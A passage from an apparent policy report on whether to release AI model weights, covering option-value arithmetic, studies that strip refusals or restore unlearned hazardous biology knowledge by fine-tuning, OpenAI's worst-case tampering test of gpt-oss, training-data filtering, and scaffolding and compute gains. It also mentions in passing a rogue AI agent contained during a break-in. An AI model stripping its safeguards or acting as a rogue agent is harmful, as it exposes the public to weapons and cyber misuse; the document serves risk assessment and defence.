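| Release now | (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 800) = 10 | (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 80) = 82 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 | 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 |

Publishing the weights now has a positive expected value, so a developer that only asked whether the benefits outweigh the risks would publish them. But waiting would be worth 66.5 more. For the served model, waiting is a small mistake, because the developer would lose 5.5 to avoid a danger it could mostly deal with later. So the same evidence about the same model supports serving it today and withholding its weights.

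The developer can also serve the model while it waits, which recovers some of the 15, and then publish the weights if nothing goes wrong.

The assumption that waiting reveals every danger is far too optimistic. If waiting reveals only a share *s* of the dangers, the developer publishes some models it wrongly believes are safe, and the value of waiting falls to 76.5 − 80(1 − *s*). Waiting is worth 36.5 if it reveals half the dangers, and it is better than publishing immediately as long as *s* is more than about 17%. If it reveals none, it is worth −3.5, which is worse than publishing immediately.

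A 17% chance of catching the problem is a low threshold, but it assumes that waiting only slightly reduces the benefit of release. If waiting reduced the benefit by 50 instead of 15, it would have to expose more than 56% of dangers to be worthwhile. Some dangers will not show up during any feasible delay, because they depend on tools that nobody has built yet.

In the example, if waiting would fully reveal whether the weights are dangerous, publishing at once is better only if the loss from dangerous weights is below 135. Delisting, hardware costs and disuse would therefore have to prevent more than 83% of the original loss of 800 to justify publishing at once. They might do that for voice fraud, but it is hard to see how they could for a virus.

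### A lower threshold for weights than for a served model

The same calculation also gives the probability of danger above which the developer should hold back. If *L* is the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and waiting reveals every danger, releasing now is best only when the chance of danger is below 15 ÷ (15 + *L*). If the developer cannot wait and must choose between releasing now and never, the limit is 100 ÷ (100 + *L*).

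| Highest chance of danger at which to release now | Weights (*L* = 800) | Served model (*L* = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| The choice is now or never | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| The developer can wait and learn of every danger | 1.8% | 15.8% |

The absolute figures apply only to this example, and real developers would not accept a 15.8% chance of grave danger. The useful result is the gap between the columns, which exists even when waiting is impossible because a mistake with weights does more harm. Being able to wait lowers both limits, but it lowers the limit for weights by a larger factor.

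A developer should tolerate a smaller chance of being wrong about releasing a model's weights than about serving a model, because each mistake with weights does more damage. It can set this lower threshold and still count the same harm equally whether it comes from an open-weight model or a served one.

Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for open weights without using the arithmetic, and they give three reasons. Publishing the weights gives everyone access at the same time, from people who follow published instructions for getting round the model's refusals to organisations with as much money and expertise as the developer. People will also run the model in places that nobody supervises. And estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open weights, because nobody knows how well the safety training will survive further training.

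If testers have already stripped out a model's refusals and measured what it can do at its worst, a developer that also lowers the threshold because users might strip out the refusals is counting the same weakness twice. The lower threshold makes most sense for a score measured on the model as released, which is how Tse and colleagues apply it. After a good worst-case test, only part of the extra margin is still needed, to cover errors in the test itself, which the developer could correct later if it served the model instead of releasing the weights.

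Tse and colleagues also allow that society might be able to tolerate the release of more capable models' weights in future, if outside researchers are good at finding threats in open models and defenders use those models to strengthen their own systems. This would require defences to improve faster than the models and the people misusing them, and a developer would have to show this for the particular danger it is worried about.

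### The lasting costs of withholding

Many supporters of open weights think the central mistake in the argument for caution is to treat withholding, as the discussion so far has, as a choice that can always be reversed and whose only downside is delay.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a good case for releasing the weights of frontier models. It accepts that weights may be impossible to withdraw. But it argues that if developers publish only weaker models, businesses and public agencies that need the best ones will have to rent them from a few companies, without being able to inspect or adapt them, and trust those companies' promises about privacy. To show how much people build on open weights, the commentary cites over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

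Some of these harms would last even if the developer later released the weights. A health service that spends three years building its records system around one company's API will not rebuild it just because the weights have become available. Small firms that could not compete in those years may have closed. Researchers who could have found a flaw in the model's inner workings will find it later, after other companies have copied the design. This kind of dependence can close off options much as a release can.

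Delaying a release can cause permanent losses, most clearly in defence. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was used to contain a rogue agent running on an OpenAI model during a break-in at Hugging Face. The article appeared on 3 August, less than seven weeks after Z.AI released GLM-5.2. If Z.AI had waited two months to learn more about the model, it would not have been available. One incident does not rule out that a served model could have done the same job. But a company in the middle of a break-in has good reasons to prefer a model on its own machines, because no outside provider can switch it off and the company does not have to send sensitive data to anyone.

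The calculation should include the losses from delay, and option value still applies when it does. In the invented example, withholding the weights was better than publishing them by 66.5, so a delay could do as much as 66 in lasting damage, on top of the 15, and waiting would still be right. That margin comes almost entirely from the loss of 800. If dangerous weights caused a loss of only 200, publishing now would be worth 70 and waiting 76.5, so lasting damage of 7 would be enough to make immediate publication the better choice. People who disagree about open weights often agree that both delay and release can cause harm, but they disagree about whether the worst outcome is a few times larger than the benefit or many times larger, and there is little data to settle it.

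Waiting can also go on too long. If the developer keeps postponing, loses another 15 each time, and learns the truth only at the end, the choice to wait is worth 22.5 after five postponements. After six it is worth 9, which is less than the 10 from publishing on the first day. A developer that keeps renewing a temporary delay can therefore end up with a worse result than if it had gambled on publishing immediately, even though each decision may have looked reasonable at the time.

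The commentary in AI Frontiers also argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. In its view, estimates of catastrophic risk do not meet that level because experts disagree so widely. Özcan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They fear that the first clear evidence of a dangerous ability may come from its misuse, when the model is already widely distributed, and they want openness to be proportional to how well a developer has demonstrated safety.

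On this point the theory of option value supports the position of Özcan and colleagues, at least for a single release. If nobody is confident about the risk and a few months of study could reduce the uncertainty, that is a reason to study first. The theory would support AI Frontiers' position if further study were unlikely to reduce the uncertainty, because requiring confidence before release would then amount to a permanent ban on the best open models.

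Rules for all models raise a somewhat different problem from decisions about one, because a government that does not restrict models this year can still restrict next year's. In 2024 a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to build up its ability to monitor models and to act as they improved, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). This approach kept the government's options open for later models, but not for those that developers published in the meantime.

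Serving a model while withholding its weights reduces many of the harms of delaying their release, but more for some users than for others. Ordinary users lose very little, and businesses lose some bargaining power and privacy. Researchers who need to look inside the model, clinics without a reliable connection, and defenders who cannot send their data to an outside company lose nearly all the benefit of a release. Giving vetted groups early access to the weights would help some of these users, but with a small risk that one group leaks them, as happened with LLaMA.

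At the start, a developer can also limit the damage by naming the tests it still wants to run, the results that would lead it to publish, and the date on which it will decide. Without such a plan, it is hard to tell a company that is waiting for evidence from one that prefers to sell access to a closed model.

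## Fine-tuning after release, and testing for it beforehand

The most direct objection to relying on a test at the release gate is that people can keep training the model afterwards. They can remove its refusals and make it better at a task than it was during testing. Testers can remove the refusals themselves and see what the model can do without them, but they can only estimate how much ability other people will add.

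### Removing refusals

Safety training mostly affects whether a model will answer a dangerous question, and has little effect on whether it has the knowledge to do so. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured willingness and knowledge separately in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from half a billion to 405 billion weights. It tested knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but close to what an attacker would need to know. It tested willingness by giving each model openly harmful requests and using a second AI model to judge whether the first had complied.

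They then multiplied the share of correct answers by the share of requests the model complied with. The safety gap is the difference between the released model's score and the same model's score without its safeguards. Suppose a model answers 80% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 4% of harmful requests. Its score is about 0.03. If someone retrains it to comply with 90%, the score becomes 0.72, although the model has learned nothing new about weapons.

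As released, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of requests, but they complied with as many as 95% after the researchers removed the safeguards. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' knowledge. The smallest Llama answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%, so the safety gap grew with the size of the model. Larger models were also better at refusing, which kept their scores low while the safeguards were on. A developer that tested only the released versions would have seen almost no difference in danger between a model with one billion weights and one with 405 billion.

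The score is a rough proxy, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that it may overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at related harmless ones. But removing the safeguards clearly took little effort, since about fifty training examples were enough. The retrained models' answers to ordinary questions were 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though larger models lost less. Another method, which needs no training, removed the refusals with almost no loss of quality.

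Safeguards are no harder to remove from more recent models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, most of them small. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because an attacker has little use for a model that has lost its abilities. The worst attack on each model raised its score above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and models with 32 and 70 billion weights resisted no better in early trials. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened some models' refusals, so a company could publish a less safe version without meaning to.

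Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that a defence can only increase the effort and resources required. Refusals still stop people who will not bother to remove them or to find a version of the model from which someone else has removed them. But pre-release testers should not count an open-weight model's refusals as evidence that it is safe to release.

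### Adding ability

Removing refusals gives an attacker access only to capabilities the model already has. A harmless example from mathematics and science shows that fine-tuning can also raise a model's scores, sometimes by a lot and very cheaply.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 difficult questions. Each question came with an answer and several paragraphs of reasoning that one of Google's Gemini models had written. Training a model on a stronger model's output is known as distillation. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven hours' work for a single chip.

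| Model | Added reasoning examples | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as released | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| The same model after the s1 fine-tuning | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| The s1 model, made to reason for longer | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

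On the AIME test, which has only 30 questions, fine-tuning alone raised the model's correct answers from 8 to 15. DeepSeek used 800 times as many examples, taken from its R1 model, and scored considerably higher. In the smaller experiment, though, the choice of examples mattered more than the number. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool worked hardly any better, and cruder ways of picking 1,000 did much worse.

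Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, but Google did not release the Gemini model that wrote the reasoning used in this fine-tuning until that December. Alibaba therefore could not have run the same fine-tuning before releasing Qwen2.5, which is a problem for the single-gate model.

It is debatable how much of the gain was new ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper which argues that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities a model already has. The s1 result fits this view, since 1,000 worked problems are too few to teach much mathematics. Fine-tuning probably taught the model to work through problems at length, using mathematics it had mostly learned already. If so, testers have some hope of finding hidden ability before release, but they have to know how to bring it out, and in this case the method spread only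 after the model was public.

Mathematics also suits this kind of training because a computer can check the answers. Software exploitation is similar, which may help explain the large gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in 2026, though Z.AI had far more resources than the s1 team. Skill in laboratory biology may be harder to improve this way, since checking an answer can take weeks of lab work.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

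A developer can answer much of this objection by doing the harmful fine-tuning itself in private before it publishes the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

OpenAI first defined the attacker it would imitate. This attacker has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of extra training on one. OpenAI gave its simulated attacker one further advantage by using its own best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes.

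The team fine-tuned the model in two ways. Anti-refusal training rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its performance on general benchmarks. The team also tried to make the model as capable as possible in a single dangerous field, either biology or cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, some of which a beginner could not have put together. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a set of hacking tools.

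The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, OpenAI's best-known closed reasoning model at the time. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the served model. It also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with human experts on the tests that experts had taken.

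In biology, the fine-tuning made a large difference on some tests. The released model refused every one of a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, so it scored zero, while the fine-tuned model did better than experts. The fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the team had trained it specifically for that. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own four tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

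In cybersecurity, the fine-tuning made little difference. On professional-level challenges it had not practised on, the model's score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, in which an attacker has to carry out a series of steps, and no model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

Wallace and colleagues give plausible reasons for the difference. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little, since the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good idea too soon, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these general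 skills before the experiment began.

The team then looked for easy gains from other methods. It trained the model on another model's successful solutions, and it added scaffolding that made the model propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither improved the cybersecurity results by more than four percentage points. In biology, asking many copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer made no difference.

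Repeated attempts helped more. If attempts were independent and each had a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the team replaced *k* with *k*^α, where α reflects how closely the attempts are related. The team estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of software could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed break-ins on a live network would probably attract attention.

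OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models, and this finding contributed to its decision to release the weights.

### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, which makes the comparison unfair. This probably overstated the risk that release would add, because fine-tuning would have raised the rivals' scores too and narrowed the gap. For a developer deciding whether to release its own model, that error is on the cautious side. However, the results are weak evidence of how dangerous the rivals could become if they were fine-tuned.

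Other limits could instead make gpt-oss look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was small and left out important skills. For instance, it had no examples of real software flaws that nobody had yet discovered. They also used simple tools and did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps an attacker would take.

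The comparison with o3 is a sensible shortcut, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below the High threshold. In biology that judgement had little room for error, because o3 was just below ChatGPT Agent, a newer model that OpenAI had released in July 2025 and was already treating as High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with o3.

The poor return on cybersecurity training may also have been specific to gpt-oss and the methods of mid-2025. Within about a year, Z.AI used further training to get large gains in exploiting software flaws. The models, tests and amounts of training were all different, so gpt-oss might not have improved as much. Z.AI's gains are still a reason not to treat the 2025 result as a permanent limit on what cybersecurity fine-tuning can do.

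Even so, this is a much better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting refusals. That method would have given gpt-oss a perfect safety score on the long biology questions.

### Tampering as a routine test

Few developers have OpenAI's resources, but less resource-intensive tests find much of what a prompt-based test misses. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested "unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model. They applied eight of these methods to Llama 3 8B to make it forget hazardous biology. They then tried to bring the knowledge back, using five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or internal signals.

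The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology questions for some of the models. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearning by representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearning by erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
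| Unlearning by tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting left the knowledge in the weights, and a little fine-tuning brought most of it back. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the method had worked almost perfectly. The leading unlearning methods failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one round of adjustments to the weights. TAR held up much better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

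Tampering tests are useful for served models too. Che and colleagues found that the models most vulnerable to some kinds of tampering also tended to be the most vulnerable to prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more of the knowledge than the best prompts did. Testers can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract. The estimate is cautious only about prompts, because an attacker with more data and patience than the testers can still fine-tune the model further.

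Tampering attacks also took less computation than the best prompt attacks, so computing requirements are a poor reason to leave them out of testing. Developers have often left them out anyway, or at least not reported them. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had published no methods or results for its tests of Llama on weapons risks, Alibaba had reported a short safety evaluation of Qwen2.5 with its safeguards in place, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of its models. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit is free software that compares models with and without safeguards, so the basic version of the test is easy to do.

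### Safeguards that survive retraining

If safeguards could survive retraining, a pre-release test would stay valid for longer. Suppose restoring a model's dangerous knowledge cost at least a million dollars. A good test result would then still hold for everyone who could not or would not spend that much. How long it held would depend on how quickly the cost fell and on whether someone who paid it published the retrained model.

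So far, the most promising method is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). For some models, they removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon before training began. They used a list of keywords to flag documents, and in some versions they then used a small AI model to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. Even with the AI check, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

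The filtered models did no worse in other subjects, but in hazardous biology they did no better than chance on a version of the test that prevents a model from comparing the possible answers. The team then tried to teach them the missing subject by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking (the representation rerouting that Che and colleagues tested).

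This is still not much resistance in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless. Collecting text that would teach someone to make a weapon would take expertise and might be considerably harder, but nobody has measured how much harder.

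The method also has a large gap, because a model can use information from its prompt that it never learned in training. When the team put the abstract of a relevant scientific paper into the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who could find the document through a search could simply read it, so the model adds little. This is fair for a single fact, but less convincing for a stronger model that could explain a difficult paper to a beginner or combine information from fifty papers.

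Evidence also conflicts on whether filtering works in commercial models. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After anti-refusal training, the two did about equally well in biology. A likely explanation is that half of a large biology collection still covers most of biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter a great deal, and that developers usually publish too little about what they removed for anyone to compare results.

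Filtering training data seems to work for precise scientific knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of its training documents. It does not reliably stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests, since neither takes any special knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it unsettled whether filtering works for cybersecurity, because the knowledge that helps someone attack a system is so closely tied to the knowledge that helps defend it.

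In a 2026 study, Hossain and colleagues tested seven methods that try to make a finished model resist fine-tuning without changing its training data. They applied them to three models with about eight billion weights each, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack, with fewer steps and very little harmful data. One defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. That could help against accidental damage or a careless attacker, but not against a determined one. The team did not test filtered models, so its results are not evidence against filtering.

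A newer defence does better. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which rehearses the attack during training. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for many steps and records how far the weights moved, a change written as δ. It then trains the real model, whose weights are θ, to keep the following quantity low:

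α × *L*(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × *L*(θ)

Here *L* measures how far the model's answers are from safe ones, and α sets how much weight the attacked version gets. The model therefore learns to answer safely both before and after an attack like the simulated one. Simulating a long attack takes a lot of compute, so PATCHER reuses each δ for many rounds of training before computing a new one.

How well PATCHER works depends heavily on the attack. On one standard set of harmful requests, attackers succeeded 56% of the time after fine-tuning a model that had ordinary safety training, and PATCHER reduced this to 18%. When the attackers used a different collection of harmful examples, PATCHER only reduced their success rate from 76% to 71%. Across all the combinations in the main experiment, which used a model with only 1.5 billion weights, between 16% and 71% of harmful requests succeeded despite PATCHER.

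There is reason to wait for independent teams to attack PATCHER before relying on it. Researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to an earlier review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when independent teams tried to break them.

### What a gate test can bound

How much assurance a gate test can give about later fine-tuning depends on who does the fine-tuning. Zhang suggests that testers describe the assumed attacker before they start, much as medical researchers register trial plans. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. OpenAI specified most of these for gpt-oss, including skill and money. It did not say how many years of future progress the attacker could draw on, which may matter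 most for a model that cannot be withdrawn after release.

| Who fine-tunes the model | What a good test can establish | How long the result is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who only removes refusals | Almost exactly what that person will get | Indefinitely, because refusals cannot fall below zero |
| A small, skilled group using public data | A reasonable upper estimate, if the developer tries harder than the group would | Until better methods, data or teacher models appear, which may take only months |
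| A well-funded laboratory or state | A minimum for what it could achieve | Not at all as an upper limit |

These periods are judgements, because nobody has tracked how quickly worst-case tests go out of date. The s1 team published its method about four months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, and Z.AI's improved model came two months after its predecessor. Progress in biology may be slower if good data is the obstacle. A well-funded laboratory or state could choose a different open model or train its own, so a release may add less to its abilities than the raw scores suggest.

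An invented example shows how time weakens the upper estimate. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on worst-case fine-tuning, finds the result acceptable and publishes the weights. Suppose also that the cost of achieving any given result halves every year. Three years later, people can achieve the same result for $125,000. That should not be a disaster, because the developer had accepted that result. But $1 million now buys training that would have cost $8 million at the time of the test, and the developer never measured what that would produce.

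The three kinds of people in the table also help one another, often without meaning to. Muennighoff and colleagues published their model, data and code, as academic researchers should. If well-meaning experts improve an open model's general reasoning, an attacker can download the improved version and then only has to remove its refusals. The gate test therefore has to allow for the best fine-tuning that anyone is likely to publish, including people who have no interest in causing harm. A test based on what a lone criminal could do unaided is too easy to pass, even if lone criminals are the main worry.

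If a model is just below the danger threshold after the developer's best attempt to make it more dangerous, the test is a poor basis for a permanent decision unless the model's safeguards have withstood serious attacks by outsiders.

Developers could find out how much margin to leave by repeating old tests with new methods. If OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss again with late-2026 techniques, it would learn how far its 2025 estimate had fallen short and could use that figure when deciding about its next open model.

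## New scaffolding, tools and inference compute after release

A released model can also become more capable while its weights, and therefore the hash of the downloaded file, stay the same. Users can put better software around it (called scaffolding or a harness), connect it to tools, or pay for it to run longer.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. It converts each improvement into the extra training that would have had the same effect, so that improvements on very different tests can be compared. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* does as well with the new method as a plain model trained with *C*′, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. Most of the methods reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. With a search method that compared many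 possible solutions, GPT-3.5 did better on programming problems than GPT-4 did with simple prompts, although GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computation to train. The search also made GPT-3.5 about 80 times as expensive to run.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on published experiments, in which researchers may have chosen tests that favored their own methods, and some of the methods included a little fine-tuning. The pattern is still a problem for a release gate, because far more people can afford these methods than can afford the training they replace.

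A year later, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studied the simplest method, letting the model try again. It allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, and for most models the share of problems solved at least once kept rising with more attempts.

### Gains on unchanged weights

More recent experiments hold the weights fixed and change only the harness. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in several coding harnesses. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites a model's harness. The table lists some of their results alongside those of Brown and colleagues and of the s1 experiment, which made a fine-tuned Qwen model reason for longer. All the models have open weights.

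| What changed | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgramBench (rebuilding software) | 45.1 | 48.7 |
| Specialised sub-agents | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgramBench | 45.1 | 49.6 |
| A complete commercial harness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgramBench | 45.1 | 52.8 |
| Automatic rewriting of the harness | gpt-oss-120b | LawBench (legal tasks) | 13.5% | 50.0% |
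| Longer reasoning | s1 | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| 250 attempts instead of one | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 15.9% | 56.0% |

ProgramBench gives a model a finished program that it can run, and the model has to write new code that behaves the same way. Hu and colleagues started with the simplest harness, which lets the model do little more than type commands into a terminal, and added one component at a time. Sub-agents, which are copies of the model that take over part of the job, helped when each had a task suited to the test, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. General-purpose sub-agents made the results worse. A component that shortened the model's record of its earlier work to save money also made them worse, probably because it discarded details the model needed later.

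A good harness seems to help mainly by keeping the model from wasting effort. In one task, the agent had to rebuild the data-processing program jq. In the simple harness, it ran 133 experiments on the original program, and its own version passed 25% of the checks. In the better harness, it ran 43 experiments and its version passed 68%. Removing tools can also help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting a model's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

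The *SIA* result is the most striking in the table because OpenAI had put the same model, gpt-oss-120b, through its worst-case test the year before. Part of the gain came from a weak start, since the 13.5% score came from the system's own first draft of a harness. In a related method, *Self-Harness* (2026), the model improves its own harness by sorting its failures into patterns, proposing small changes, and keeping those that pass a test.

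A stronger model can also write the harness for a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues had leading models build harnesses to help GPT-5.4-mini, a served model, with four tests of working out what people know and believe. The builders could practise on 5% of the questions. The best harness raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.91, mostly by moving the reasoning out of the model and into ordinary program code. On one test the builders found rules that gave away the answers, so the score overstates what GPT-5.4-mini could handle with the harness. The same approach could still let a model from 2026 improve an open-weight model from 2024.

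Retrieval lets a model look things up in a collection of documents. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one early retrieval method had a compute-equivalent gain above 43 on one test of predicting text, and lower gains on others. The greater safety concern is that documents can supply knowledge the developer filtered out of the training data, as happened with the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

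Most of the evidence on larger computing budgets comes from served models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raised the token limit per task far above the usual level.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
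| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual limits were already generous. In cybersecurity, all ten models the team tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours, and with 50 million, they could reliably complete tasks that take about 14 hours.

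### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a harmful task each time it tries. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance that it succeeds at least once is therefore

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If a model succeeds on 2% of tries, a tester who allows ten tries has an 82% chance of seeing no success. Even 100 failures in a row would not rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate of almost 3%. At that rate, the next person's 100 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

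The calculation depends on two conditions: the tries must be independent, and the user must be able to recognise a success.

In practice, tries are often not independent, because a model that lacks a necessary fact will fail every time. OpenAI's team allowed for this in its gpt-oss estimate. An average success rate of 2% could mean that the model has a 2% chance at every task, or that it always completes 2% of the tasks and never completes the rest, in which case extra tries add nothing. Real results lie between these extremes. If DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had had the same 15.9% chance of making each software repair, 20 tries would have been enough for 97% of them, but it took 250 tries to reach 56%.

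Recognising success is easy for some tasks. A break-in either works or doesn't, and software can check a mathematical proof. Without such a check, it may be hard to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a set of mathematics word problems. As the number of tries per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 83% to 98%. But when they picked one answer per problem using standard methods, such as taking the most common answer, the share they got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

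McFadyen and colleagues found a similar difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting models resubmit their answers added 25 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, but only 9 when it did not. The 9-point gain is a generous estimate because a question counted as solved if any submission was correct, whether or not the model could identify which one.

An imperfect check can approve more wrong answers than right ones. If 2 answers in 100 are right, a check that approves both of them and 5% of the wrong ones will approve about seven in total. The user can run all seven if they are code, but if they are laboratory procedures, trying each one might take weeks and use up materials that are hard to get.

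When running costs fall, the same budget buys more tries. Suppose each try costs $1 and an attacker has $100. If the model succeeds at a task on 0.25% of tries, the attacker has a 22% chance of solving it. If the price falls to an eighth, the same $100 buys 800 tries and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9975^800, or about 86%. The weights have not changed, but the cheaper computation has almost the same effect as multiplying the model's success rate per try by eight.

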